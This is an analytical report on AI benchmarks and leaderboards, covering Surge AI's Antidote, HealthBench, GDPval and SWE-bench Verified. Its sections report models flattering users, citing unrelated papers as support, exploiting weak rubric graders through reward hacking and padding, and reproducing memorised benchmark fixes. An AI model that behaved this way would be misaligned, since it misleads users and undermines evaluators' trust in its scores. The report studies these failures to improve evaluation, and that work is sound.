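### The cost of a less flattering model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend, so Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

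In his December memo, Altman then called for better use of user signals. OpenAI says that it has changed its training to keep those signals from having too much influence, and that it balances them with expert review. The company finally set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, according to Fortune (2026), but that was about 100,000 people, and some of them protested.

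## Antidote: experts judging everyday answers

On Antidote, Surge AI's leaderboard, specialists judge which answer people would still be glad of a month later. Their judgments replace the quick user reactions that OpenAI relied on.

Surge AI's *Blog* dates the leaderboard's launch to 21 May 2026, nearly six months after the company published its audit of 500 Arena votes. The launch post also has a second date, 1 November, which is probably when it was last edited. By mid-November the leaderboard ranked 47 models.

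### What the raters do

Raters work in their own fields, so doctors grade medical advice, lawyers grade legal reasoning and engineers grade code. Surge AI says in its launch post that every prompt comes from a rater's own history, such as a bug they were stuck on or a decision where a mistake would have had serious consequences. The raters sent these prompts weeks earlier and often know how the problem turned out.

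The raters read answers in full, open the citations and run the code, which can take hours for a single response. They also judge matters with no right answer, such as the tone of an apology, and mark models down for flattery. In one of Surge's examples, a rater submits an essay draft written in 15 minutes and a model calls it a masterpiece.

In Surge AI's published examples, a rater compares two answers and picks a winner. The company's *Benchmarks* page reports the results as what it calls an "elo score" with a 95% confidence interval. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1099, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol was 18th with 1027. If Surge uses the standard Elo formula, raters would prefer Fable 5 over GPT 5.6 Sol about 60% of the time.

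### Working links to the wrong papers

In one of the launch post's examples, a user asked how to repair their dopamine receptors, the proteins through which the brain responds to dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and reward. One model wrote a long essay with numbered sections, a table ranking treatments by strength of evidence, and a link after every claim to PubMed, a database of medical research. The other model separated established findings from what is still theory and distinguished findings in rodents from those in people.

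Raters with expertise in pharmacology and neuroscience read the PubMed pages the essay linked to and found that the papers had nothing to do with the claims attached to them. Some of the recommended treatments would have made the user's problem worse. The essay still looks better supported at first sight, and even a suspicious reader who clicked a link would be reassured, because the pages were real.

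This is a good example of an error that style control can't correct for and that few unpaid voters would find. But Surge chose the example to promote the leaderboard, and it doesn't show how often checking changes a verdict. Surge says that someone skimming would pick the wrong answer "every time", but reports no public vote on this pair. Surge could ask its raters to choose once after a quick read and again after checking, then publish how often they changed their minds.

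### What Surge has not disclosed

Neither the launch post nor the rankings page gives the number of raters, the number of comparisons or how often two raters agreed on the same pair. Surge has not released the prompts or explained how it chooses which models to compare. It also doesn't say how it fits the scores, whether it adjusts them for style, or whether raters can see the models' names.

Hiding the prompts protects against contamination, but the other omissions have no such benefit. Arena publishes its past rankings as a dataset, and Scale AI has described how Showdown chooses pairs and calculates and adjusts its scores. Outsiders can question those methods in detail, but they have to trust Surge about Antidote's.

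The confidence intervals do allow a rough estimate of the number of comparisons. If two models are evenly matched and there are no ties, then:

standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of comparisons)

Fable 5's interval runs from 1085 to 1112, which implies a standard error of about 7 points and roughly 2,500 comparisons. Estimating the number for each of the 47 models in the same way, then halving the sum because each comparison involves two models, gives a total of about 65,000 comparisons.

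At an hour each, 65,000 comparisons would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. A large workforce could do that, but the checks lasting hours seem more likely to be exceptions. The estimate of 65,000 may also be too high if, for example, Surge counted several ratings of the same pair as independent when it calculated its intervals. Publishing the median time per comparison would show how carefully raters read a typical answer.

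### The same models on two leaderboards

If experts and the public reward different things, they should rank the same models differently. The closest available Arena and Antidote rankings are from the same week. IT之家's weekly report on Arena, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), covers 9 to 15 November, and Antidote's scores were the same on 11 and 18 November. Nine models appear in both rankings.

| Model | Arena score | Antidote score | Arena place among the nine | Antidote place among the nine |
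|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 1099 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 1042 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 | 1065 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | 1042 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 | 1087 | 5 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 1487 | 1077 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1484 | 985 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1482 | 1030 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1482 | 1067 | 9 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two places:

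ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 77.5 / 720 ≈ 0.35

That is weak agreement, and other dates give similar results. The correlation is 0.34 for the 13 models that appear both in Antidote and on Arena's 22 October list, and 0.29 for the 11 shared models that IT之家 listed in early September. It rises to 0.43 for seven of those 11 (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max), so the choice of models matters more than the date.

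With so few models, a single model can change the correlation a lot. Leaving GLM 5.3 out of the November comparison raises it to 0.57, and leaving out Fable 5 instead lowers it to 0.07. Two unrelated rankings of nine models would have a correlation of at least 0.35 about one time in six.

The nine models are also very close on Arena. Only 3 points separate the first four, so their order could easily be due to chance, and another ranking is unlikely to reproduce it. Surge's list includes much weaker models, such as Amazon's Nova 2 Pro with 819 points. If both lists covered the whole field, they would probably agree more, because almost any sensible judge can tell a very weak model from a strong one.

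Arena and Antidote may also have tested the same models at different settings. Developers let users choose how much work a model does before answering, and Arena tested Fable 5 on "High" and Kimi K3 on "Max". Antidote's table doesn't list settings. In August, Surge AI's writing leaderboard, *Hemingway-bench*, listed most models at their default settings, though Kimi K3 was on maximum. If Antidote does the same, some of the disagreement may come from the settings.

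The prompts also differ. A specialist's old work problems and an Arena visitor's questions could favour different models even if the same person judged both. Arena's October list uses style control, while Surge reports no such adjustment. The low correlation is consistent with voters rewarding polish and experts rewarding substance, but several more mundane explanations would account for it too.

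The size of the gaps is more suggestive. On Arena, the best of the nine models leads the worst by 22 points, enough to win 53% of the time. On Antidote, the best leads the worst by 114 points, enough to win 66% of the time. If Antidote has no ties, counting about a third of its verdicts as ties would still leave a gap of about 72 points. Careful judges would produce wider gaps, as the Berkeley students did when they rejudged Arena's battles, but so would judges who share a strong taste, good or bad.

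Antidote is also slower to cover new models. Arena's top four that week had no Antidote score, so someone choosing between the newest models in November could consult only Arena's crowd-voted rankings.

### Professional writers as judges

Hemingway-bench, which Surge AI launched on 4 February 2026, gives some idea of whether Antidote's ranking is more than noise. Its judges are professional writers, including screenwriters, poets and speechwriters, and its prompts range from bedtime stories to emails to a landlord. Surge AI discloses more about this leaderboard than about Antidote. At launch, it was based on more than 5,000 comparisons in which the judges did not know which model wrote which text. The judges also rated eight narrower qualities, such as coherence, humour and truthfulness.

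Across the 13 models that appear on both Antidote and Arena's October list, Antidote's correlation is 0.83 with Hemingway-bench and 0.34 with Arena. Two lists full of random error would not agree as well as Antidote and Hemingway-bench do. Surge produces both, however, and they may share some raters, settings and kinds of prompt. The high correlation shows that Surge's experts have consistent preferences, but not whether other people would benefit from following them.

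Writing is hard to judge because there may be nothing to look up. One user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Moonshot's Kimi K2 wrote a story that used four metaphors in its first five sentences and followed the heroine until years after college. Several judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. The model grader used by EQ-Bench, another writing leaderboard, chose Kimi's story and scored it higher for originality and writing quality.

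The judge's complaint that the story ends long after college is easy to check, but the complaint about metaphors is a matter of taste, even if several professionals share it. Surge says EQ-Bench's grading agreed with its expert writers as little as 43% of the time. Without knowing how often the writers agreed with one another, a reader can't tell how much of that disagreement came from errors in the grading.

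Surge's two leaderboards also suggest that the most capable model may not give the best everyday answers. GPT 5.6 Sol led Surge's advanced mathematics benchmark with 83.2%, yet 17 models scored higher on Antidote. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 66 points lower than the older Qwen 3.7 Max, and their intervals don't overlap. Surge AI argues that dense, exhausting writing makes a brilliant model less useful, and that some of the most capable models are unpleasant to work with.

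### Can an expert see a month ahead?

The best argument for the one-month claim is that the raters have hindsight. An engineer who spent three days finding the cause of a bug can tell at once whether an answer would have led to it, while an Arena visitor still facing the same bug has to guess. Even without hindsight, a specialist can rule out answers that are bound to disappoint, such as one that relies on an invented court case.

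But Surge says only that raters "often" know the outcome, and its own examples suggest that they sometimes don't. In the dopamine example, the person asking and the experts judging seem to be different people. They also seem to be different people in the launch post's other Antidote example, in which a user who worked in Latham, New York, asked where to live. A rater from the area found that most of the restaurants one model recommended did not exist, but did not know where the user had moved or whether they liked it there.

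Even a rater who knows the outcome hasn't tried both answers. Someone who solved a problem another way knows what worked for them, but has to imagine what would have happened if they had followed the model's advice.

Hindsight can also favour a lucky guess. Suppose a rater once had a rash caused by a new detergent. Answer A immediately gives detergent as the cause, while answer B lists three likely causes and explains how to tell them apart. The rater knows that A was right and may prefer it, but B would help more people, including those whose rash has another cause.

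Supporting the claim would require a follow-up of ordinary users, and Surge reports none. It could recruit people with a real question, give each one of two answers at random, and ask a month later what they did and how it went. If experts can predict which answer will work out better, people who received the answer the experts preferred should do better. The study would need about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good outcomes from 70% to 75%.

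Such a study would have to measure more than satisfaction, since people like the man who skipped his brother's wedding can stay happy with a flattering answer. Surge's raters may judge his interests better than he does, but then Antidote would measure what experts think is good for people rather than what people will be glad of.

### Selling the alternative

Surge profits from distrust of public votes and, like Arena, ranks its own customers' models. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to the episode description of Unsupervised Learning's podcast interview *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025). In the interview, Chen called optimising for LMArena "basically optimizing for clickbait".

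The ranking gives no obvious sign that Surge favours its customers. Anthropic and Google hold the first five places, but Meta's best model is 17th and OpenAI's is 18th, behind several Chinese models. Surge would probably have ranked Meta and OpenAI higher if it wanted to flatter its customers. The larger concern is that Surge decides what counts as a good answer, recruits the people who apply that standard and sells data for training models to meet it. An independent group could test the standard by having other experts rejudge a random sample of Antidote's comparisons.

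A developer could tune a model to these raters by hiring similar specialists, collecting thousands of their preferences and rewarding the model for answers they would choose. Surge asks developers not to optimise blindly for Antidote, but it also advertises the benefits of training on its data. Its blog reports that a small model gained 10.1 and 8.5 points on two outside tests after training on 1,000 expert-written rubrics from another Surge benchmark. Those gains suggest that expert data can teach skills that carry over to other tests.

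Some tuning of models to score well on Antidote would also be welcome. If the raters open every citation, the surest way to please them is to cite papers that support the claim. The raters are easier to fool on qualities they can't check, such as tone, taste and apparent honesty. A model could learn to sound candid by adding caveats and keeping its formatting plain, much as other models learned to sound enthusiastic for Arena's voters.

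Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score would inflate results on Antidote too. With a standard error of 7 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 11 points too high on average, enough to lift a model from sixth place to third. The launch post doesn't say whether developers may test unreleased models on Antidote.

If raters reward models for criticising a hurried draft, a developer may end up with a model that criticises every draft. Surge could check for this by including some work that deserves praise, such as a few essays that professional editors already consider excellent.

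## HealthBench and GDPval: professional grading and its automation

Surge AI has disclosed little about how Antidote's specialists reach their verdicts. OpenAI has disclosed far more about HealthBench and GDPval, two expert-graded benchmarks it released in 2025. In HealthBench, a model grader applies criteria that physicians wrote in advance, whereas in GDPval, professionals compare finished work and choose the better piece.

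### Writing the criteria or judging the work

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and that it covers 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations are synthetic and others come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. The doctors wrote 48,562 grading criteria, about ten per conversation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades each answer against the criteria for its conversation.

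For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers. They had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than one applicant in ten contributed tasks. Each professional turned a piece of their past work into a task, often with the files needed to do it, and supplied their own finished version. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts checked each task before it went into the benchmark.

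To score a model, the team had it attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times. Three professionals from the task's occupation then compared each attempt with the human version without knowing which was which. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

| | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 conversations | 1,320 pieces of work, 220 of them public |
| Experts | 262 physicians | At least five in each of 44 occupations, so 220 or more |
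| Who grades | GPT-4.1, using the physicians' criteria | Professionals, using their own judgment |
| Score | Points earned, as a share of the points available | Share of comparisons that the model wins or ties |
| Agreement between experts | 55–75% | 71% |
| Agreement between experts and a model grader | 55–75% | 66% |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable. HealthBench's describe verdicts on single criteria, and GDPval's describe verdicts on whole pieces of work.

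### A rubric worked to a score

A HealthBench criterion can carry anything from −10 to +10 points. The score for a conversation is:

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points)

In an invented example, a man writes that his calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. Two models answer him.

| Criterion | Points | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
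| Says it could be a blood clot and advises seeing a doctor the same day | +10 | Met | Met |
| Says to call an ambulance if he has chest pain or trouble breathing | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about earlier clots or recent surgery | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Suggests massaging the calf, which might dislodge a clot | −8 | Met | Not met |

The positive points add up to 25. Answer C earns all of them but loses 8 for the massage, so it scores 17/25, or 68%. Answer D scores 13/25, or 52%.

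Answer C scores higher although it contains the only harmful advice. A doctor might agree, since D leaves out the ambulance, or might reject C because of the massage. The formula can't reject an answer for a single mistake, because no criterion can subtract more than 10 points and enough good points will outweigh that. D also gets no points for avoiding the massage.

A conversation's score can be negative if an answer does more harm than good. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on training open medical models, explains that the benchmark's overall score is the average across conversations and that the standard scoring code raises a negative average to zero.

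### What the experts catch

The man with the sore calf might well vote for an answer that never mentions an ambulance, because he doesn't know the warning is missing. A good rubric makes it easy to count such omissions, which are hard for a public voter to see.

GDPval's professionals can notice problems that nobody thought to write down. They took 109 minutes on average to assess the first piece of work they saw for a task. The most common written reason for a loss by Claude, Gemini or Grok was that the model hadn't followed the instructions. Responses from Gemini and Grok often lacked a promised file, which a voter who only skims the covering message could miss.

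A win rate doesn't record how bad the losing work was, though, and one catastrophic failure could matter more to an employer than a dozen narrow wins. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review work by GPT-5 that had lost. They most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for work that would insult a customer or give the wrong diagnosis.

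GDPval also tests work under unusually good conditions. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the model gets everything it needs at the start. When the team cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### How often the graders agree

In the second review of GPT-5's losing work, graders rated the model's version better than the human's 23% of the time. Professionals with the same job often disagree about which of two reports they prefer.

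Patwardhan and colleagues measure this by giving a verdict of 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and ½ for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Two professionals agreed 71% of the time on average, and a professional and the experimental model grader agreed 66% of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so the five-point gap is more significant than it looks. The professionals are 21 points above 50%, and the model grader is 16 points above it.

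The model grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with human graders most often on work by weak models, because that work is easy to tell from a professional's. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers, and they still recommend human grading.

HealthBench relies on its model grader for every score, so the grader's accuracy matters more. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but they were far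 from applying one standard.

The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict doctors don't explain the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement slightly, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of its variation.

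OpenAI calculated agreement differently and got 55 to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 is about as good a grader as another physician, which is a fair argument for using it. But the verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, so they don't directly test how well GPT-4.1 handles the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

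Model graders also repeat certain mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a cheaper grader accepted a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer left unsaid. In the rest, the answer touched on the right topic without making the required point. For example, an answer to the man with the sore calf might mention chest pain without telling him to call an ambulance and still get the 8 points.

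### Longer answers collect more points

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this on a different medical benchmark by telling two models to be concise, to answer as usual or to give detail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's typical answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900. Both models' scores rose with length. The instructions changed the content as well as the length, so the longer answers may have deserved some of the extra points.

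OpenAI added a correction for length to HealthBench Professional, a harder test for clinical work that it released in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a physician's slides on the benchmark, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

*MeditronFO* applies the same formula to shorter answers, which gain points. If answer C in the example above had 4,500 characters and answer D had 800, C would fall from 68 to about 61 and D would rise from 52 to about 56. The adjustment shrinks C's lead from 16 points to about 5, but C still wins even though it includes the massage.

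The length correction can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, a set of the more difficult conversations, the medical model KMed-31B scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 until the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adjusted for length. The adjusted scores were 25.3 for KMed-31B, 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700, and the deduction for this set is steeper, at 3.9 points per 500 characters. These figures imply raw scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

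Like style control, the correction penalizes extra text at the same rate whether it is padding or a necessary warning. Very short answers can leave out too much. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system of several cooperating AI agents, reports that the system's average rubric score was 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.68 for answers between 2,000 and 3,000.

### Scores since release

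HealthBench's scores rose quickly at first. In 2025, OpenAI reported raw scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians, was already close to saturation, with GPT-4o scoring 88.7% and GPT-5 scoring 95.7%.

The raw score then fell to 55.6% for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, with answers averaging 1,764 characters, according to *HealthBench* on LLMReference, a site that tracks benchmark results. Shorter answers are a more likely reason for the drop than weaker medical knowledge, though a change in the test settings could also have contributed. Anyone comparing raw HealthBench scores from different years could easily mistake a change in writing style for a change in medical ability.

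HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks in three areas: clinical consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* explains that about a third come from doctors who were trying to find weaknesses in the models. At launch, ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals, scored 59.0. The GPT-5.4 model behind it scored 48.1 on its own, and answers by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

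The physicians' lower score is weak evidence that the chatbot is a better doctor. Physicians don't normally write for a checklist, and one who gives only the most important piece of advice will score lower than a model that gives it along with six others. HealthBench Professional tests only written answers, so it doesn't test whether a doctor can examine a patient or notice that someone looks frightened.

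By September 2026, the leading scores listed by the software company Vellum were 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had run the evaluations with a wrong setting, so a lead of about 3 points in the earlier figures deserves little weight.

### When models judge GDPval

Human grading takes more than an hour per comparison, which is too slow and expensive for a leaderboard that adds new models every week. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, therefore runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. In early 2026 its only judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

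The current version has three judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and one of them decides each comparison, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The judge receives the text of the documents and images of their pages, so layout can influence the verdict. The company fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash set at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 led the company's recent table with 1866. On the usual scale, that 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means it would win about 82% of their comparisons.

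GDPval-AA compares models only with one another, not with human professionals. An employer therefore can't use a score of 1866 to judge whether a model does the job as well as an accountant, and that comparison was the original benchmark's main attraction. The rise from 1428 to 1866 doesn't measure progress either, because the company has changed the judges and the reference model.

Using three judges limits the effect of any one model's bias. All three could still share a bias, such as favoring documents that look thorough. One judge, Claude Opus 5, also comes from the same company as the leading model.

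Artificial Analysis counted GDPval-AA towards version 4.3.2 of its main index but left it out of version 5.0.1. The office-work test with the most weight in version 5.0.1 is AA-Briefcase, which was also in version 4.3.2. It scores presentation and quality of analysis separately before combining them, so readers can tell whether a model is doing well because of its presentation. Another of the company's tests, built with the legal AI company Harvey, gives a task zero if the work contains a serious invented claim, however many criteria it meets. Harvey had found that when two answers were otherwise complete, its experts' preference often depended on hallucinations. Answer C would have scored zero under a similar rule for dangerous advice.

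### Better work or better scores?

GPT-4o beat the human professional in 12.5% of GDPval comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 39.0%. OpenAI changed a great deal between the two models, so the rise doesn't show how training specifically for GDPval would affect the score.

GPT-5 lost comparisons on GDPval mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any faults. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points with no further training.

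That gain is partly a real improvement, since a client can't use a report full of black squares. But the prompt didn't add to GPT-5's knowledge of law or accounting, so the gain also shows how much presentation can affect a careful, blind comparison. The blinding was imperfect too, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

*MeditronFO* reports that the HealthBench score of Apertus-70B, an open model, rose from 39.4 to 49.3 after further medical training, while its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Adjusted for length, the score rose from 35.7 to 40.3, a gain of 4.6 points instead of 10.0. Roughly half of the improvement could therefore have come from longer answers. The rest may well reflect better medical answers, although a model graded these too.

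MDIA's developers tuned their system to the 525 public cases in HealthBench Professional. They checked how scores varied with answer length, then wrote rules for cutting filler while keeping drug doses, warning signs and other details likely to earn points. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Successive versions scored 52.2, 58.5, 61.7 and 62.7, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. These rules are good practice for any medical writer, but the developers tuned and tested the system on the same cases, so the final score probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

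The most worrying evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and rewarded it for each criterion that a model grader marked as met. With a weak grader, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Its HealthBench score rose at first, then fell by a quarter of the gain, so HealthBench helped to expose the problem.

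With a stronger grader, the HealthBench score kept rising until training ended. Three leading models then compared answers from before and after this training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual accuracy and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

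The rubrics used in training help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is more balanced, but 76% of its weight still rewards inclusion. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

The experiment used a small model and ran each kind of training only once. The judges without a rubric were also models, and physicians might have valued the extra detail more. Still, the result shows that a rubric score can rise while answers get worse in ways the rubric barely covers. Developers could check for this by asking physicians to compare answers from before and after training without using the rubric. GDPval already relies on expert comparisons of this kind.

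### OpenAI as examiner and candidate

OpenAI designed both benchmarks, supplied the model graders and entered its own models. At HealthBench Professional's launch, GPT-5.4 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Specific criteria leave less room for favouritism than asking which answer is better overall, but the grader still has to judge whether a vague sentence meets a criterion.

The results don't look rigged in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI's own published results for the original GDPval put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first, with wins or ties in 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenMFM notes that OpenAI chose HealthBench Professional's tasks partly because they were difficult for its own models, which should make the test harder for those models than for their rivals.

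OpenAI has a less visible advantage because it defines what counts as a good answer. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes how OpenAI's network of physicians reviews ChatGPT's health answers, identifies failures and develops evaluation criteria. OpenAI then uses HealthBench to measure progress. If the same views of good medical advice shape both the product and the test, OpenAI's models should do well without anyone cheating. Patients benefit if those views are right, but the score can't measure whether they are.

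Outsiders can at least run the tests themselves. HealthBench and HealthBench Professional are public, and Artificial Analysis runs both with the length adjustment.

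## SWE-bench Verified: what happened to a benchmark with public items

HealthBench's conversations and criteria have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has been public for longer, and so have the correct answers to its tasks. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later.

### From a bug report to a tested task

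SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One task is based on a user's report that Django, a popular framework for building websites, accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django's developers fixed this by changing one symbol in each of two patterns that usernames have to match. A model attempting the task gets the report and Django's code from before the fix, and has to write its own.

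Two sets of automated tests then check the result, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches fixes that break something else. The model is not shown the tests, and it gets credit only if it passes all of them. Nobody reads the answer, but grading still relies partly on expert judgment because the project's own developers wrote the tests.

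The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Its weakness was that the projects' developers had written their tests to check only one particular fix. In one task, the issue report describes only a setting that has no effect, but to pass, a model has to produce a warning in the exact words the developers later agreed on in a discussion it can't see.

OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 for unclear instructions and for tests that might reject valid solutions, and a single rating of 2 or 3 excluded it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 that were left. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect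 if the screening had removed impossible ones.

The bug reports and fixes were public because the projects are open source. OpenAI also published the selected tasks and the reviewers' ratings, so anyone could run the benchmark or look for faults in it. OpenAI warned at the time that the tasks were probably in the training data of models trained on internet text. Half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier and nearly half come from Django, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI.

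### From 33% to 97%

The table lists leading scores among generally available models. The scores come from OpenAI, the listing site There's An AI For That, and *SWE-bench Verified*, the results page of the model-testing company Vals AI.

| Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | There's An AI For That |
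| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | There's An AI For That |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI |

Some of the rise comes from better scaffolds, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and edit code. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. Developers have also left out tasks that wouldn't run on their systems, and the omitted tasks vary between developers.

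By September 2026 the benchmark was saturated. Only four tasks separated first place from third, and Vals AI had stopped running it on new models.

### The tests that rejected correct fixes

When progress slowed in the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI looked into whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

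- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the report didn't ask for. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered extra work. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three at once and the tests check all of them.
- The other seven had various problems.

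The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't check. Brand and Denain had estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%, after judging 14 of 40 especially hard tasks to be invalid. Both figures are high, given that three reviewers had already cleared each task.

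OpenAI called the 82 faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a model can sometimes predict a function's name from the project's naming conventions. A model could also pass by reproducing a memorized copy of the original fix.

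### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and a note that it was probably introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1).

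To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to prompt each model for details. A judge model rated how much new information each model revealed, and a further check of the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes.

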